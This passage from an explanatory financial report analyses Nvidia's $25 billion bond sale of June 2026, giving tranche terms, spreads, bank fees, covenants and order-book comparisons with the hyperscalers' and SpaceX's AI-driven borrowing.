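In those three months, Amazon's operations brought in $26.0 billion, and it spent $43.2 billion on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. Covering the shortfall of about $17 billion took only about a third of the new debt. Amazon spent another $15.4 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, and added about $20 billion to its cash and securities. It is also shorter of cash in the first quarter than over a full year, because it collects much of its cash in the holiday season. But it planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, so it was likely to use that extra cash and securities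 soon.

### SpaceX prepares to borrow

While Nvidia was selling its bonds, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, was preparing a large bond sale. SpaceX had also started building AI data centers, and its shares had begun trading on 12 June after the largest initial public offering in history.

SpaceX needed to refinance a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company while it arranges longer-term funding. Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX Lines Up Blue-Chip Credit Ratings* (2026) reports that much of the loan paid off expensive junk debt at Musk's social media and AI companies. The loan made up most of SpaceX's $29.1 billion of long-term debt at the end of March. It was due in September 2027, but SpaceX had to repay at least part of it within six months of raising money through the share offering or certain kinds of new debt.

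SpaceX's finances were much weaker than those of Nvidia or the largest hyperscalers. It lost $4.28 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion. Its free cash flow for 2025 was minus $14.12 billion, and an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets expected about minus $28 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). But it had contracts to sell computing power to Google for $30 billion through mid-2029 and to Anthropic for about $45 billion over roughly three years.

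On 11 June, four days before Nvidia's sale, SpaceX was telling investors that all three main rating agencies considered it investment grade. None had published a rating yet, though agencies sometimes give companies private ones. Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights found no precedent and said that "negative earnings are not typically associated with an investment-grade company".

On 18 June, Moody's rated SpaceX Baa1, Fitch BBB-plus and S&P BBB, all with stable outlooks, according to Singh's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. S&P's rating was one step above the lowest investment grade and six steps below Nvidia's AA. S&P thought the space and satellite internet businesses were strong, but expected the AI investments to cause free cash flow deficits of billions of dollars for several years. SpaceX raised $25 billion from bonds within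 days, according to Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 Billion Bond Sale Meets Skepticism from Debt Investors* (2026).

### Data-center debt on other companies' books

Other companies owe some of the debt behind the hyperscalers' data centers. A company that needs more computing power can rent a data center that someone else has borrowed to build. A developer or a group of investors typically sets up a separate company for the project. That company sells bonds, builds the data center and uses the tenant's rent to pay the bondholders. The bonds appear on the project company's balance sheet, and the tenant reports only a lease. Under US accounting rules, the lease usually stays off the tenant's balance sheet until it can start using the building.

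One such project company is Meridian, a joint venture between the cloud start-up FluidStack and Next Frontier, a business of the investment firm Coatue Management. Meridian raised $5.7 billion from a high-yield bond in April 2026, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026). Any company that rents Meridian's capacity can use new data centers without adding the $5.7 billion to its own reported debt. US companies sold $26.6 billion of high-yield bonds for AI infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

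This arrangement moves some of the risk to the project's lenders, who can lose money if the tenant leaves at the end of its lease and nobody replaces it. But the tenant has usually promised to pay rent for years, whether or not it needs the computing power. A hyperscaler's reported debt can therefore understate how much it has committed to pay. Oracle, for example, had tens of billions of dollars of future commitments, mostly for chips and long-term leases.

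### The total by June 2026

Estimates of AI borrowing vary with what they include. Aviva Investors counted roughly $170 billion of bonds, in all currencies, sold by the hyperscalers between January and 26 June. The count covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft, though Microsoft sold none. It leaves out Nvidia, SpaceX and the project companies that build data centers for others.

Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026) reports that by late June the hyperscalers' investment-grade deals had already passed their 2025 total and were on pace for the $250 billion that the bank BNP Paribas had forecast for 2026. Aviva Investors' figure implies a much faster pace, about $350 billion a year. BNP Paribas may have been counting only dollar bonds, of which the hyperscalers had sold $107 billion.

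Morgan Stanley used a broader measure, AI-related debt issued worldwide. It counted nearly $236 billion from January to the end of May, about four times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). This is at least $66 billion more than Aviva Investors' total, even though the count ends almost four weeks earlier, so a large part of the borrowing must have come from other companies or from debt other than bonds. Nvidia's $25 billion would add about a tenth to Morgan Stanley's figure.

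## The sale of 15 to 18 June 2026

Nvidia filed its plans, took orders and set the terms on Monday, 15 June 2026, and received the money on Thursday, 18 June. The sale roughly quadrupled its debt, from $8.5 billion to $33.5 billion.

### From filing to pricing in one day

On Monday morning Nvidia filed a preliminary prospectus with the SEC. It listed seven sets of notes due between 2028 and 2056, but did not specify how much Nvidia wanted to borrow, according to Oninvest, an investment news site. Companies normally leave the amounts blank at this stage because they don't yet know how many orders they will get, and fill them in after agreeing on terms with their banks.

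Nvidia could start selling immediately because it had filed most of the paperwork in advance through a shelf registration. The registration covers "an indeterminate amount" of securities, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice filed when the sale was complete. Large companies with a record of regular reporting can use a type of registration that takes effect as soon as they file it.

Nvidia also skipped the usual calls with investors. The racecourse company Churchill Downs held one on the morning it took orders for its $500 million sale. Nvidia had more reason than most companies to answer lenders' questions, because it hadn't sold bonds for five years. One of Reuters' sources said the sale surprised investors because Nvidia had said little ahead of time. Investors had its latest quarterly accounts and S&P's upgrade from four days earlier, but they had only hours to decide whether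 to lend for up to thirty years.

The surprise may have helped Nvidia. When investors expect a company to issue a lot of new debt, some sell its existing bonds first, which widens the spread before the new sale.

Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley ran the sale, and Citigroup and HSBC had smaller roles. All the terms were final by 5:30 p.m. New York time, the cut-off the underwriting agreement set for the information on which investors bought the notes.

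### How $20 billion became $25 billion

Nvidia first published an amount for the sale, $25 billion, in the term sheet it issued once the terms were final. It did not announce a $20 billion sale and then increase it, though this is a common error. The lower figure came from unnamed people who spoke to journalists during the day. Bloomberg's sources said "at least $20bn", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks at least $20bn*. Reuters' and CNBC's sources said $20 billion.

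Some later reports omitted "at least" or did not use the final amount. The headline of The Decoder's *Nvidia joins AI debt boom with $20 billion bond sale* leaves out "at least", although the article includes it. On Tuesday, Axios still wrote that Nvidia had "set out to sell $20 billion", and described the sale as four times the size of each of Nvidia's last two, but at $25 billion it was five times the size.

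The banks probably started with an informal target of about $20 billion, since three news organizations heard the same number, though they may have shared sources. Bloomberg's phrase "at least" suggests that Nvidia was open to borrowing more from the start. Investors then placed about $85 billion of orders, which let Nvidia borrow an extra $5 billion and cut the spread.

One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia capped the sale at $25 billion to keep its spreads low. Even so, enlarging the sale at all was unusual for such a highly rated company, judging by the 2023 study by Hotchkiss, Sun and colleagues. Nvidia increased the sale by a quarter, slightly less than the average increase in that study, but the extra $5 billion matched the total it borrowed in its 2021 sale.

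### The seven tranches

The table gives the terms from Nvidia's term sheet. Each tranche matures on 15 June of the year shown.

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Treasury yield | Spread (basis points) | Yield to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $3.5 billion | 4.250% | 4.073% | 20 | 4.273% |
| 2029 | $3.5 billion | 4.350% | 4.117% | 25 | 4.367% |
| 2031 | $4.0 billion | 4.500% | 4.193% | 35 | 4.543% |
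| 2033 | $3.5 billion | 4.750% | 4.326% | 45 | 4.776% |
| 2036 | $4.0 billion | 4.950% | 4.473% | 50 | 4.973% |
| 2046 | $3.0 billion | 5.550% | 4.981% | 60 | 5.581% |
| 2056 | $3.5 billion | 5.625% | 4.978% | 65 | 5.628% |

The banks set each yield by adding the agreed spread to the yield on a particular Treasury bond. For the ten-year notes, the Treasury bond yielded 4.473% and the spread was 0.50 percentage points, so investors were to earn 4.973%. The banks then set the coupon at 4.95%, a rounder number just below that yield. Investors paid $998.21 for each $1,000 of notes, and this discount made up the difference.

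Spreads rise with maturity because a longer loan leaves more time for the borrower's business to weaken. The spread on Nvidia's thirty-year bonds was 45 basis points wider than on its two-year bonds. The thirty-year Treasury yield was also about 90 basis points above the two-year yield, so Treasury yields accounted for about two-thirds of the extra interest Nvidia paid to borrow for thirty years instead of two.

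Nvidia's borrowing costs have risen since 2021 entirely because Treasury yields have risen. In 2021 it sold ten-year notes at a yield of 2.05%, less than half the 2026 figure. The spread over Treasuries on its ten-year notes fell from 55 basis points in 2021 to 50 in 2026, even though it borrowed five times as much in one day.

The average maturity, weighted by amount, is 10.7 years. Nvidia has to repay $11 billion within the first five years and another $7.5 billion by 2036. The remaining $6.5 billion is due in 2046 and 2056.

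Two series of the new notes mature on the same dates as notes from the 2021 sale. Nvidia must repay $3.5 billion of new notes and $1.25 billion of old ones on 15 June 2028, and $4.0 billion of new notes and $1.25 billion of old ones on 15 June 2031. The old notes due in 2028 pay 1.55% and the new ones 4.25%. Both are unsecured, and the old notes trade at a lower price that makes up for their smaller coupon.

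### What Nvidia pays in interest

A year's interest is each tranche's amount multiplied by its coupon, added up. In billions of dollars, that is

(3.5 × 4.25%) + (3.5 × 4.35%) + (4.0 × 4.50%) + (3.5 × 4.75%) + (4.0 × 4.95%) + (3.0 × 5.55%) + (3.5 × 5.625%) ≈ 1.21

Annual interest of $1.21 billion on $25 billion of bonds works out to an average coupon of 4.83%. The average spread over US Treasuries, weighted by the size of each bond, is 42.5 basis points. Nvidia therefore pays roughly $106 million a year more than the US government would on the same borrowing. The other $1.1 billion or so reflects the general level of interest rates.

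The sale raised Nvidia's annual interest about sixfold, from $243 million to $1.45 billion, while its debt rose fourfold. Still, at the pace of the April quarter, Nvidia would generate enough free cash flow in a little over two days to cover a year's interest on the new notes.

Nvidia pays interest on the notes every 15 June and 15 December. The first payment, due on 15 December 2026, is about $594 million, slightly less than half a year's interest because the notes only began to earn interest on 18 June.

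If Nvidia repays no tranche early, it will pay about $14 billion in interest. The two longest tranches make up 26% of the borrowing but about two-thirds of the interest. Nvidia would pay $5.9 billion in interest on the $3.5 billion of thirty-year notes alone. Inflation will probably reduce the real value of the later payments considerably.

### The discount and the banks' fee

Nvidia sold $25 billion of notes and received $24.917 billion before expenses. Investors got part of the $83 million difference as a discount on the notes' face value, and the banks got the rest as fees.

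Investors paid about $36 million less than face value for the notes. This discount is in effect a small amount of extra interest, since Nvidia will repay the full face value at maturity. Its size depends mostly on how the banks rounded the coupons. The twenty-year notes have the largest discount, $3.70 per $1,000, because their coupon is about 0.03 percentage points below their yield and the discount has to make up for that gap over twenty years.

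The banks earned about $47 million by buying the notes from Nvidia for less than they charged investors. For example, they paid $996.21 for each $1,000 of ten-year notes and charged investors $998.21, a difference of $2. The prices below are per $100 of notes.

| Due | Investors paid | Banks paid | Discount to investors | Banks' fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $99.957 | $99.877 | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |
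| 2029 | $99.953 | $99.853 | $1.6 million | $3.5 million |
| 2031 | $99.810 | $99.690 | $7.6 million | $4.8 million |
| 2033 | $99.847 | $99.697 | $5.4 million | $5.3 million |
| 2036 | $99.821 | $99.621 | $7.2 million | $8.0 million |
| 2046 | $99.630 | $99.330 | $11.1 million | $9.0 million |
| 2056 | $99.957 | $99.557 | $1.5 million | $14.0 million |
| **Total** | | | **$35.9 million** | **$47.4 million** |

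In millions of dollars, Nvidia's proceeds were therefore

25,000 − 35.9 − 47.4 ≈ 24,917

The fee averages 0.19% of the amount sold and rises from 0.08% on the two-year notes to 0.40% on the thirty-year notes. Longer notes probably carry higher fees because their prices move more when interest rates change, so a bank that can't resell them quickly could lose more.

Goldman Sachs agreed to buy 29% of each tranche, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley 28% each, and Citigroup and HSBC 7.5% each. The $24.917 billion is before other costs that Nvidia paid, including SEC filing fees and the fees of the rating agencies, the trustee, and its own lawyers and accountants.

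### The three days before settlement

By Monday evening the banks had agreed to buy all $25 billion of notes, but the money and the notes did not change hands until Thursday. The underwriting agreement allowed the banks to withdraw in the meantime if, for example, a major rating agency downgraded Nvidia or announced that it was reviewing the company's rating for a possible downgrade, as S&P does with a CreditWatch negative listing.

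The banks could also have withdrawn if Nasdaq had suspended trading in Nvidia's shares, or if they judged that an outbreak or escalation of war involving the United States had made the sale impracticable. War was a real possibility that week. Mealha reports that the United States and Iran had only just announced a framework deal to end their conflict.

Each bank was responsible only for its own share of the notes. If one had failed to pay and nobody else had agreed to buy its notes, Nvidia could have made the other banks buy them, but only up to one-eleventh of the total. That would have covered Citigroup's or HSBC's share, but not any of the three lead banks' shares.

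In return, Nvidia gave the banks a long list of assurances, including that its accounts fairly presented its finances, that its controls over financial reporting were effective, and that it had no undisclosed off-balance-sheet arrangements that could have a material effect. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had to provide letters about the figures in the prospectus. Nvidia also agreed to cover the banks' losses if the prospectus was misleading. These assurances mainly protect the banks, but they also help investors indirectly by giving both Nvidia and the banks a reason to check the prospectus carefully.

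None of the exit conditions stopped the sale, which Nvidia completed on 18 June. The banks were due to wire the money at 9:30 a.m. that day and receive the notes through the Depository Trust Company, which keeps the central electronic record of most US securities. US bond trades normally settle in one business day, but new bonds often take longer because the lawyers still have documents to finish.

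### What the lenders can and can't rely on

The notes are senior and unsecured, so Nvidia pledges no collateral. It also doesn't have to set money aside each year for the final repayment. The minimum purchase is $2,000, and buyers can add to that in multiples of $1,000.

The terms don't limit how much more Nvidia can borrow. It promised the banks not to sell similar notes before settlement, but that promise lasted only three days. Nvidia can also add to any of the seven tranches later without the existing holders' consent. More debt could hurt those holders in a bankruptcy. If a company has $20 billion left for unsecured lenders who are owed $40 billion, they recover 50 cents on the dollar, but they recover only 25 cents if it has borrowed and lost another $40 billion by then.

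Under the main covenant, if Nvidia merges into another company, or transfers or leases substantially all of its assets to one, that company must take over the notes. Without this rule, Nvidia could move its business into a new company and leave its lenders with a claim on a company with almost no assets. The covenant doesn't stop a merger with a weaker or more heavily indebted company, as long as that company takes over the notes.

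The notes that Nvidia sold in 2020 include protections for holders, such as limits on pledging assets and a buyback offer after some takeovers. The certificate that sets the terms of the 2026 notes adds none of these protections. If Nvidia later pledged assets to another lender, that lender would have first claim on those assets. Investors often accept weak covenants from strong companies because the events that covenants guard against seem unlikely.

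Investors in the new notes, like holders of the older ones, rank behind the creditors of Nvidia's subsidiaries. The parent company, NVIDIA Corporation, owes the money on the notes but does part of its business through subsidiaries. It lists three as significant: NVIDIA International in Delaware, NVIDIA Singapore, and Mellanox Technologies in Israel.

If one of these subsidiaries failed with $10 billion of assets and owed $7 billion to its suppliers and staff, they would take the first $7 billion, leaving $3 billion for the parent company. The noteholders would share that $3 billion with the parent's other creditors. This matters more for Nvidia than for most companies because its commitments to suppliers are so large, at $119 billion at the end of April. Suppliers with contracts signed by a subsidiary would have a claim on that subsidiary's assets ahead of the noteholders.

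If Nvidia breaks one of its other promises, normally only the trustee, Computershare, can sue. Investors can sue on their own only if holders of at least 25% of a tranche have asked Computershare to act and offered to cover its costs, and Computershare has not acted within 60 days. For a $3.5 billion tranche, 25% is $875 million of notes. The rule makes it harder for one aggressive fund to sue Nvidia over a technicality, but it also slows down other investors. US law separately protects each investor's right to sue for an overdue payment.

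### Early repayment

Nvidia can repay any of the notes early, but it gains little by doing so unless maturity is close. To replace them with cheaper debt if interest rates fall, it has to pay investors a "make-whole" price, rather than face value, to compensate them for the interest they would have received.

Nvidia calculates this price by discounting the remaining payments at the current Treasury yield plus 5 basis points for the two shortest tranches or 10 for the others. It pays the resulting amount or face value, whichever is greater, plus any interest owed since the last coupon.

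For example, suppose that in June 2031 the ten-year notes have five years left and Treasury yields have fallen to 3%. If investors want a spread of 35 basis points, as they did on Nvidia's five-year notes in 2026, a $1,000 note with a 4.95% coupon trades at about $1,073. The make-whole price, calculated at a rate of 3.1%, is about $1,081. Nvidia would pay $8 more than the note is worth, so it would lose money by replacing the debt.

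If Treasury yields have instead risen to 6%, the same note trades at about $941, but Nvidia would have to pay $1,000 to redeem it. Buying notes from willing sellers in the market would cost less.

Nvidia can redeem all but the two-year notes at face value shortly before they mature. The period is one month for the three-year and five-year notes, two months for the seven-year notes, three months for the ten-year notes and six months for the twenty-year and thirty-year notes. This gives Nvidia some choice over when to replace maturing debt, so it doesn't have to sell new bonds in a bad week for the market. Investors give up very little, since at most six months of interest remain.

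### The ratings at issue

The term sheet gives expected ratings of Aa1 from Moody's, one step below its top rating, and AA from S&P, two steps below its top rating. Moody's had a positive outlook and S&P a stable one, so Moody's was more inclined to raise its rating. Moody's had already upgraded Nvidia from Aa2 since March 2025.

When S&P upgraded Nvidia four days before the sale, it also raised its ratings on all the company's existing debt, according to Asianet Newsable. If Nvidia had sold the notes a week earlier, S&P would probably have rated them AA-minus.

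The coupons on Nvidia's notes do not change with these ratings, though some companies' bonds pay a higher coupon after a downgrade. If an agency cuts Nvidia's rating, noteholders bear the loss through a lower market price, and Nvidia pays more only when it next borrows.

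## Why investors placed $85 billion of orders

Reuters and Bloomberg each cite one unnamed source for the $85 billion figure, and Nvidia's term sheet doesn't mention orders. Mealha, drawing on Bloomberg's report, writes that orders reached "as high as" $85 billion, which suggests that the figure is the peak of the order book, before the banks cut the spread. At the peak, investors had asked for 3.4 times as many bonds as Nvidia sold.

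Reuters' source also said most of the demand came from the United States. Nvidia announced and priced the sale in one day, so investors in Asia and Europe probably had little time to take part.

### Why order books overstate demand

Some of the $85 billion was probably padding by investors who expected the banks to cut their orders. Suppose a hundred funds each want $250 million of Nvidia's bonds, or $25 billion in total. If each asks for three times that, orders reach $75 billion, and the banks have to cut every order to a third. Each fund gets the $250 million it wanted and concludes that it was right to pad its order.

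Padding also tends to grow over time. *I like big books and I cannot lie*, an article by the bond-market news service GlobalCapital about the oil company Saudi Aramco's first bond sale, mainly blames hedge funds. These funds often resell new bonds for a quick profit, so banks give them small allocations, and the funds ask for even more next time. European rules have banned inflated orders since 2016, but regulators struggle to prove that an investor didn't want everything it asked for. The article also describes Uzbekistan's first bond sale, which drew $8.5 billion of orders for $1 billion of bonds, but the bonds fell in price the next day. If investors had wanted another $7.5 billion of them, they would probably have bought in the market and pushed the price up.

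Real demand for Nvidia's bonds at the opening spread was almost certainly more than $25 billion. Otherwise the banks could not have cut the spread so far and still sold all the bonds.

Some investors withdraw when the spread narrows. One banker told 9fin, a credit news service, that as a bond's price approaches fair value, investors "get more price sensitive and they jump out". GlobalCapital's *Don't fear attrition, watch the spread* reports that the drug company AstraZeneca lost 44% of its €8.4 billion of orders this way in August 2026, and that two other European borrowers lost just over half of theirs. All three still had more orders than they needed, and GlobalCapital argues that such losses are usually nothing to worry about.

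If Nvidia's $85 billion order book shrank by 18.6%, the average that Hotchkiss and colleagues found, about $69 billion of orders remained, or 2.8 times the bonds sold. Even if it shrank by half, the remaining $42.5 billion was 1.7 times the bonds sold, enough to complete the sale.

### What attracted investors

Nvidia had very high credit ratings, and its cash flow easily covered the interest. Lauren Wagandt, a portfolio manager at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, called Nvidia a very high-quality company, according to 金融界's *英伟达五年来首次发债* (2026), a Chinese news report.

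Nvidia's bonds were also scarce. The company had only $8.5 billion outstanding, while Alphabet's total debt had passed $100 billion. A fund that had already bought as much of Alphabet's or Amazon's debt as its rules allowed could still have plenty of room for Nvidia's. Funds that track a bond index also need to buy some of any large new issue that joins the index.

Nvidia sells chips for data centers but doesn't build large data centers itself. Its lenders therefore avoided some of the risks of lending to hyperscalers, such as construction delays and buildings that don't earn back their cost. MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, found in July that technology companies' dollar bonds had wider spreads than the broader market. It attributed the gap to worries about capital spending, the amount of new debt, project risk, new technology and uncertain returns.

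Nvidia avoided only some of these problems. Over 90% of its revenue comes from data centers. If its customers decided that their data centers weren't profitable, they would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia's lenders would indirectly face much the same risk.

The timing also helped, as it would have helped any strong borrower that week. Investors had put more money into bond funds than they withdrew for 13 months in a row, and the fund managers needed to invest it. The framework agreement between the United States and Iran had also just calmed the market. Mealha reports that it pushed investment-grade spreads to their narrowest since early February, before the war.

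### What the demand was worth to Nvidia

The banks opened the thirty-year bonds at a spread of about 90 basis points and closed them at 65. On that $3.5 billion tranche, the difference saves Nvidia

$3.5 billion × 0.25% = $8.75 million a year

or about $260 million over thirty years. Discounted at the bonds' own yield, the saving is worth roughly $125 million today. The Chinese report, citing the Financial Times, says that the spread on the ten-year bonds fell from 75 basis points in early discussions to about 50. On $4 billion of bonds, that saves another $10 million a year.

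These sums overstate what the strong demand was worth, because the banks never expected to sell at the opening spread. In the study by Hotchkiss and colleagues, the average investment-grade bond's spread also narrowed by 25 basis points during the day. Nvidia's thirty-year spread fell by a larger proportion, 28% compared with 16% for the average bond.

Oracle's spreads narrowed by roughly 30 basis points in February, leaving its ten-year bonds at 145 basis points, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026). The reduction was larger than Nvidia's in basis points but proportionally smaller, at about 17%.

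### How Nvidia's order book compares with others

Orders for Nvidia's bonds were large in dollars but unremarkable for the size of the sale. The table compares peak orders for eight large sales of dollar bonds.

| Sale | Bonds sold | Peak orders | Orders per dollar sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 billion | About $125 billion | 4.2 |
| Oracle, February 2026 | $25 billion | About $129 billion | 5.2 |
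| Alphabet, February 2026 | $20 billion | Over $100 billion | Over 5 |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $37 billion | About $126 billion | 3.4 |
| Meta, April 2026 | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8 |
| **Nvidia, June 2026** | **$25 billion** | **$85 billion** | **3.4** |
| SpaceX, June 2026 | $25 billion | $90 billion | 3.6 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 |

Meta's October sale set a record for orders, passing the $120 billion that CVS drew in 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Oracle then broke Meta's record. Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) treats the smaller volume of orders for Meta's April sale as an early sign that investors were tiring of such deals.

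Nvidia received orders for 3.4 times the bonds it sold, which is also below the 2026 average of about four times for US investment-grade sales, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). The ratio is lower partly because Nvidia enlarged its sale. The same orders would have been 4.25 times its original target of about $20 billion. Alphabet also enlarged its sale, raising $20 billion instead of an expected $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Embarks on Global Bond Spree to Fund Record Spending* (2026). Amazon raised $37 billion after targeting $25 billion to $30 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B*.

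A more important reason is that investors place more orders when a borrower pays more. Oracle had the highest known ratio in the table and one of the weakest credit ratings. Its ten-year spread of 145 basis points was about 50 basis points wider than the average for US companies rated BBB, so Oracle was paying investors unusually well for the risk. SpaceX, which was losing billions of dollars a year, also drew more orders than Nvidia for the same amount of bonds. The order books therefore don't show which of these companies investors considered safer.

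Comparisons over time can also mislead, because some order figures are peaks and others are final totals. Orders for Amazon's July sale fell from about $62 billion to $41 billion after the banks cut the spread, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026), so they were 2.5 times the value of the bonds at the peak and 1.6 times at the end. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated that hyperscalers' orders per dollar of bonds fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July, according to Ma's *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (2026). Demand clearly weakened, but if Slok compared peak orders in February with Amazon's final orders in July, the fall looks steeper than it was.

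### How Nvidia's spreads compare with others

Spreads are a better guide to how investors judged each company. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have S&P ratings in the AA range, as Nvidia does, but Nvidia paid a lower spread than any of them on its longest bonds.

| Sale | Longest bond | Spread (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, June 2026 | 30 years | 65 |
| Alphabet, February 2026 | 40 years | 95 |
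| Amazon, July 2026 | 40 years | About 125 |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 50 years | 130 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 40 years | 147 |

Nvidia's bond is ten or twenty years shorter than the others, which accounts for some of the gap. The Alphabet figure, from Bloomberg's *Alphabet Set to Raise $20 Billion From US Dollar Bond Sale* (2026), is probably the fairest comparison, because Alphabet sold its bonds in early February, when spreads across the market were about as narrow as in mid-June. Nvidia paid 30 basis points less than Alphabet. Nvidia's spread rose by only 5 basis points between its twenty-year and thirty-year bonds, so another ten years of maturity would probably not have closed the whole gap.

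Meta's figure comes from The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens*. Meta's five-year bond of October 2025 is a closer match in maturity. It had a spread of 50 basis points, according to the financial data company PitchBook, while Nvidia's five-year bond had a spread of 35. This comparison is less exact because the two sales were eight months apart, but it supports the same conclusion.

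Investors therefore accepted lower yields from Nvidia than from companies with similar ratings. They probably did so for the same reasons they ordered the bonds, mainly Nvidia's small debt and low capital spending.

### Early trading

Nvidia's longest bonds lost some value in their first days. By 26 June, eleven days after the sale, spreads had widened by 8 basis points on the twenty-year bonds and by a similar amount on the thirty-year bonds, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), a news site for financial advisers. If Treasury yields had stayed the same, that would have cut the price of the twenty-year bonds by about 1% and the thirty-year bonds by slightly more. The loss on $1,000 of thirty-year bonds would have been about $12, or roughly two and a half months' interest.

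GlobalCapital calls trading after a sale "the true and more accurate gauge" of whether the borrower and its lenders got a fair deal. By that measure, the price favored Nvidia. The spread on its thirty-year bonds narrowed by 25 basis points on the day of the sale, then widened by about a third of that amount in later trading. Buyers of new bonds usually make a small gain. In a study by Hotchkiss and colleagues, the average bond's spread was about 2.5 basis points narrower in its first trades than at the sale, after adjusting for moves in the wider market. The Nvidia figures aren't adjusted this way and cover more days, so some of the widening may have had little to do with Nvidia.

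SpaceX's buyers did much worse. Spreads on its bonds widened by up to 66 basis points after the sale, despite $90 billion of orders, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, had expected some widening, "but not this much". Trzcinka blamed the fall in SpaceX's shares, the increase in the size of the bond sale and investors' difficulty in pricing such an unusual company.

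Oracle's bonds of September 2025 fell more slowly. The $18 billion sale drew $90 billion of orders, but by early February the bonds' spreads were 60 to 80 basis points wider. TwentyFour Asset Management thought the main cause was uncertainty about how much more Oracle and the other hyperscalers would borrow. Spreads on Oracle's existing bonds narrowed by around 30 basis points when the company announced that it would sell bonds only once in 2026. Nvidia gave its lenders no such promise about future borrowing.

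## Why a company with so much cash borrowed

Nvidia has given only one public reason for the sale, and it is broad. In its term sheet, Nvidia said the money was for "general corporate purposes, including the repayment and refinancing of outstanding notes", and a spokesperson repeated this to Reuters. In 2021 Nvidia had written only that general purposes "may include, among other things, repayment of indebtedness". The firmer wording in 2026 suggests that Nvidia meant to repay some debt. It has not disclosed how much, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars*.

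All the other explanations come from unnamed people who knew about the sale, or from analysts and journalists.

### Refinancing the old notes

Nvidia owed $8.5 billion on its old notes, so it could have repaid all of them at face value and still had about two-thirds of the new money left. Refinancing debt therefore cannot have been the main reason for the borrowing, although on the day of the sale Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia's first bond sale since 2021 seeks $20bn+* that it was.

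Only the $1 billion note maturing in September was due before 2028. That is 4% of what Nvidia borrowed in June, and about two days of free cash flow at the April quarter's pace.

Nvidia could have repaid the other six notes early, but it would have been replacing them with debt at higher interest rates. The table compares each old note with the new note closest to it in maturity.

| Old note | Old coupon | New coupon | Extra interest a year |
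|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 billion due 2028 | 1.55% | 4.25% | $33.8 million |
| $1.50 billion due 2030 | 2.85% | 4.35% | $22.5 million |
| $1.25 billion due 2031 | 2.00% | 4.50% | $31.3 million |
| $1.00 billion due 2040 | 3.50% | 4.95% | $14.5 million |
| $2.00 billion due 2050 | 3.50% | 5.55% | $41.0 million |
| $0.50 billion due 2060 | 3.70% | 5.625% | $9.6 million |
| **Total** | | | **About $153 million** |

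The notes' market price reflects the same loss. Redeeming all seven at face value would have paid holders about $1.1 billion more than the notes' reported market value in April (Nvidia, 2026). That is roughly the present value of the extra interest in the table over the lives of the notes.

Nvidia could instead have bought the notes from willing sellers at the market price, which was below face value. It would have gained nothing, since the discount existed only because of the notes' low coupons, which already benefited Nvidia.

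Refinancing therefore explains about $1 billion of the sale, and Nvidia could easily have paid that from its own cash.

### A benchmark for Nvidia's cost of credit

One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia borrowed mainly to establish a liquid benchmark for its cost of credit, and less to fund capital spending. A bond is liquid if investors trade it often and in large amounts. Its yield then shows what lenders are charging the company that day, and banks can use that yield to price the company's next bond.

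Nvidia's old notes were a poor guide for pricing new bonds. The largest was only $2 billion, and smaller bonds tend to trade less. None matured between June 2031 and April 2040, so a bank pricing a new ten-year Nvidia bond in May 2026 had no Nvidia bond of similar maturity to compare it with. The bank would have had to estimate a spread from Nvidia's five-year and fourteen-year notes and from other companies' bonds, and investors would probably have wanted a slightly higher yield for the uncertainty.

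The new notes fill the gap with maturities of two, three, five, seven, ten, twenty and thirty years, the same seven maturities at which the US Treasury regularly sells notes and bonds. Investors can therefore find each Nvidia note's spread by comparing its yield with that of a recently issued Treasury.

Banks can also estimate spreads for maturities between those of Nvidia's existing bonds. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell a fifteen-year bond, and its spreads are still where they were on 15 June. The ten-year notes had a spread of 50 basis points and the twenty-year notes 60, so the new bond should have a spread of about 55. The banks might add 5 basis points to attract buyers and start talks with investors at close to 60. If investors had no guide and asked for 70 instead of 60, Nvidia would pay another $5 million a year on a $5 billion bond.

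A benchmark could also help Nvidia when it guarantees its partners' leases. In fiscal 2026 it agreed to guarantee some of their building leases, up to $3.5 billion in total, in exchange for warrants (rights to buy the partners' shares at a set price). A landlord who accepts such a guarantee is relying on Nvidia's credit, and can now check how bond investors judge it. Nobody involved in the sale has named this as a motive, but Nvidia offered more support of this kind in August.

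The tranche sizes fit the benchmark explanation well. Nvidia borrowed between $3 billion and $4 billion at every maturity, including a combined $6.5 billion for twenty and thirty years at coupons above 5.5%. A company that only wanted cheap money for a few years would have sold mostly short-term notes.

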